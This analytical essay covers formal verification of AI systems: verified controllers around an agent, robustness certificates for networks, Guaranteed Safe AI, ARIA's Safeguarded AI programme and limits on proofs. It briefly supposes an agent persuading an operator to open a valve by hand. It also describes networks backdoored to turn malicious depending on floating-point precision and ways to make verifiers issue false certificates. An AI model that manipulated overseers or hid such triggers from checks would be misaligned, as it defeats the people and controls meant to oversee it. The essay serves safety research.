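A proof about an ordinary program such as zlib can follow the program's logic one instruction at a time. A neural network has little logic to follow, because it is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. Nobody can point to the weights that make it recognise a full tank.

Suppose the tank's owner puts an AI agent in charge of the plant. The agent watches the water through a camera, orders deliveries and sends commands to the valve. The owner could ask for a theorem about the software that relays the agent's commands, about how the agent's neural network processes a camera image, or about how the agent's decisions affect people nearby. Each theorem is harder to state formally than the one before.

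### The code around the model

The owner can put the small verified controller between the agent and the valve. The controller forwards the agent's commands but closes the valve whenever the reading is above 90. The tank theorem still holds, even if someone trained the agent to cause a flood, because its proof covers every command the agent could send and involves no facts about the network.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists other tasks of this kind as within reach, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Another approach moves some of what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of this approach with the example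 of a physicist who could program an algorithm to steer a rocket, but not how they recognise their mother.

A verified controller restricts only the actions that pass through it. The agent could still order the wrong chemicals, or email an operator a plausible reason to open the valve by hand. If the agent can only command the valve, the theorem covers almost everything it can do, but then there is little reason to use an agent.

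### A network's answer near one input

Nobody has a formula for telling which camera images show a full tank, so researchers prove a narrower property called *robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a quick way to check this. A toy network is enough to show how it works. The network takes two brightness readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

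$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2).$$

It answers "full" if the margin $m = 3h_1 - 4h_2$ is positive. The check has four steps.

1. Run the network on the image. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, so the margin is 4 and the answer is "full".
2. Work out how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The first layer can at most double it, since replacing negative numbers with 0 never moves two points further apart. The second can turn a distance of 1 into a difference in margin of at most $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.
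3. Multiply these factors to get the *Lipschitz constant*, $L = 2 \times 5 = 10$. The margin can never change by more than 10 times the distance between two images.
4. Compare the margin with $L\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the margin can fall by at most 3, from 4 to 1, so the answer stays "full" and the check certifies the image.

With more than two possible answers, the winning one needs a large enough margin over each of the others:

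$$m(x) > L\,\varepsilon.$$

The check can reject images that are robust. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it assumes the margin could fall by 5 and so does not certify the image, although the margin would stay above 0.39. Accepting such errors makes the check fast, and it takes only milliseconds per image on the networks Murray tested. Verifiers that aim never to reject a robust image must solve a problem whose difficulty can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

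A certificate can cover a wrong answer. If the network mistakes an empty tank for a full one, the check may still certify that answer. The region a certificate covers is also small. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Murray uses a distance of 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 784 pixels by about 1 percent of its range is enough to reach that distance. Condensation on the camera lens would change the image far more.

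### Certificates that fail on real computers

The four steps assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so a computer that works out $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gets 0. It gets 1 in the 64-bit format, or in either format if it subtracts before it adds.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs for which verifiers' guarantees were false. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported misclassified images within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

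Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) later produced much larger failures in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They hid sums like the one above inside a network that reads digits, and used the results to switch the network between normal and malicious behaviour. One version was right on 98.11 percent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Other versions responded to the order in which the computer added numbers, which can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images it handles at once.

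All ten verifier set-ups tested on these networks missed the switch that depended on precision and the best-hidden of the switches that depended on order. That order-dependent switch never activated in any of the eight computing environments tested, so it demonstrates a gap in the verifiers rather than a practical attack. The precision switch did work in practice, so an owner who downloads a network from a stranger has reason to worry about it.

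Murray tested whether the cautious check described above leaves enough margin for rounding errors, using a formally verified checker that does its own calculations exactly. For three ordinary networks, a search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the standard distances.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because adding a constant doesn't stretch distances. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.06 apart, so the network loses fine detail that the later subtraction can't restore. Its accuracy on test images fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and the search found a nearby image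 with a different answer for 24 of them. For a similarly altered network that classifies colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent.

Rounding, like a soundness bug in a proof checker, is therefore a small worry when the network's developer is honest and a serious one when the developer is an adversary. Murray requires a margin large enough to also cover the most that rounding could shift the network's outputs for any input within the distance $\varepsilon$. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and, for most of the networks, few of the others. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that performs the check is unverified Python.

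An annual competition compares verifiers on standard hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the competition aims to compare methods by speed and by the size of problem they can handle. A fast verifier may still assume exact arithmetic, so the tank's owner would also need to ask which arithmetic a certificate applies to.

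### Grading the guarantee

Even a perfect robustness certificate covers only images. To make a claim about people, an engineer needs a description of how the AI's outputs change the world. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a *world model*. Their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines it with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on its own scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

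| Component | Low on the scale | Further up | Near or at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 5: formal parts that an AI wrote and people audited | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
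| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

A guarantee in this framework can be either a proof that harm is impossible or a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

The original tank theorem scores well on two of the scales. It holds whatever the readings are, which is level 5 for the world model, and its proof is short enough for a person to check, which is level 10 for the verifier. Its specification reaches only level 3, because it is a hand-written statement of one limited property. But the owner cares about overflow, and the world model for a claim about overflow would probably reach only level 3. The levels are therefore useful for comparing two guarantees of the same claim, but can mislead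 when the claims differ. No failure rates are attached to the levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues give no rule for combining them. Averaging them would hide a weak component, as it did in the scoring methods that Graydon and Holloway examined.

The specification and the world model are hardest to get right when a safety claim involves people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. An engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a range of possible actions instead of predicting one, and that the verifier check safety for each. The range is hard to choose. If it includes everything the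 tank's operator could do, no agent will pass, because the operator could always open the valve by hand.

They also give a simple way to discount a guarantee for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan of $n$ steps with a proof of safety will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If the model has an independent one in 1,000 chance of error at each step, the chance that it makes no errors over 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. The error rate also has to hold for whatever plan the AI chooses. An AI that searches widely for effective plans may settle on one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it, so an error rate measured in ordinary operation could be far too low.

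### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA moved the programme's £18 million for training specialised AI models into tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that training specialised ones for the programme had become much less worthwhile. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international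 agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple remains an adviser.

As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though Ammann still names power grids and clinical trials as later applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

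Ammann recalls an encouraging precedent in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA doesn't give failed modelling as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence against Guaranteed Safe AI. But most of the new money is going to software and hardware, for which engineers already know how to write specifications, so the results will provide little evidence about whether anyone can guarantee an AI's effects on people.

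### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal guarantees about what an AI's actions will do are out of reach because nobody can model the world well enough. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to the complete set of symbolic rules that such a proof would need.

Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws of physics are known for everything people ordinarily encounter, away from black holes and the early universe. Each branch of engineering also has its own formal models and design rules, which experiments connect to those laws. He argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. He also described a narrower aim than proving an AI harmless, which is to build infrastructure that a hostile AI provably cannot break.

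The reply about physics is the least convincing. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't let an engineer derive how a pump or a liver behaves. Engineers instead use approximations that work for one kind of problem, fit them to measurements, and add safety margins for whatever the approximations leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even with perfect knowledge of physics, one couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

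They have two other answers to Dickson's kind of objection. The first is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. But ruling out every harmful plan, as a verifier must, takes a much more complete model than an attacker needs to make one plan work. And people can't use an accurate model inside a network if they can't read it. The second answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and seL4's developers claim the same advantage for their list of assumptions, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to act on.

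The objection is weaker against Omohundro's narrower aim. An engineer can state precisely that a program never leaks its encryption key. It is far harder to state precisely that a program never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Proving that would require a description of every other system the program might contact, and proving a similar claim about a new piece of DNA would require a description of the human body.

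Some people who work on formal methods therefore treat proofs as one layer of protection among several. In their view, even when a program is proved to meet its specification, attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the world, such as the timing leaks that seL4's model omits. Ammann similarly says that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the proving. In response, the programme aims to develop better ways for people to examine those assumptions, and monitors that raise an alarm when observations stop matching the model.

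This middle view fits the evidence best. It explains why verified components have held up well while the systems around them have failed, and it allows a proof to be useful without a model of a whole society. Under this view, a proof about an agent's container should make us much more confident in the container but hardly more confident in the agent's advice.

### Formal evidence weaker than proof

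The computation needed for proofs about the network itself grows quickly with the network's size. Even for toy versions of the networks behind language models, known proofs of accuracy require computation that grows almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. Some advocates of formal methods have given up on such proofs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded, has looked for a less demanding alternative to proof, which it calls a *heuristic argument*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the earlier example, two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, so the first estimate is that both fail on one demand in a million. When somebody points out that both fail on the same hard demands, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. Unlike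 the conclusion of a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can move in either direction as people notice new considerations.

Heuristic arguments might suit neural networks because they can ignore coincidences that nobody has reason to expect, whereas a proof has to rule out every possible coincidence among billions of weights. ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to appear in tests, and to detect when a network gives a familiar answer for a different reason than usual. Its original proposal left open whether any general procedure can turn these arguments into sensible estimates.

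A heuristic argument can miss a coincidence that someone has planted. In the networks that Szász and colleagues built, large numbers cancel exactly in one kind of arithmetic but not in another. An estimate that treated the weights as unrelated would miss this until somebody pointed it out. An assessor could reasonably treat a heuristic argument as some evidence for a network from a trusted developer, but as much weaker evidence for one supplied by an adversary.

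### A theorem about the limits of verification

Dickson's objection is practical, but Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that complete verification is mathematically impossible. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

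Hasan encodes a single decision by an AI, including its input, its output and the policy it should follow, as a string $x$. Let $P(x)$ mean that the output complies with the policy, and let $K(x)$ be the string's complexity. The theorem is that, for any sound proof system and every large enough $n$, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \text{ and } K(x) > n.$$

Suppose a formal system could prove, for some large $n$, that a particular string $x$ has no description shorter than $n$. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of a statement of this form, and print the $x$ in it. The program would need only a fixed amount of text plus the digits of $n$, so it would be a description of $x$ much shorter than $n$, which contradicts the proof.

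The theorem is correct, but the statements it covers are unprovable only because of their claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, and the same limit applies when $P(x)$ is added to the statement. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant decision above a given complexity. That would require some true statements of the form $P(x)$ to be unprovable on their own, which the theorem doesn't show.

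A log of the tank is a counterexample. Let $x$ be a log of a million random sensor readings, each with the controller's command beside it. Its complexity is very high, but a checker can go through it line by line and prove that every reading above 90 has "closed" next to it, without having to prove that the log is complex.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision instead of relying on one universal verifier. This is a sensible design, but some fixed system has to check the proofs, so if Hasan's conclusion were correct, it would rule out this design too.

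Older results limit what a theorem can cover. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will do something forbidden. Any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can check also leaves some true statements about programs unproved. But these limits, like the impossibility results that De Millo and colleagues cited, concern the general case. If the proof for a particular program fails, an engineer can rewrite the program. This is harder with a trained network because nobody writes its weights by hand, although developers can train a network in ways that make robustness certificates easier to obtain.
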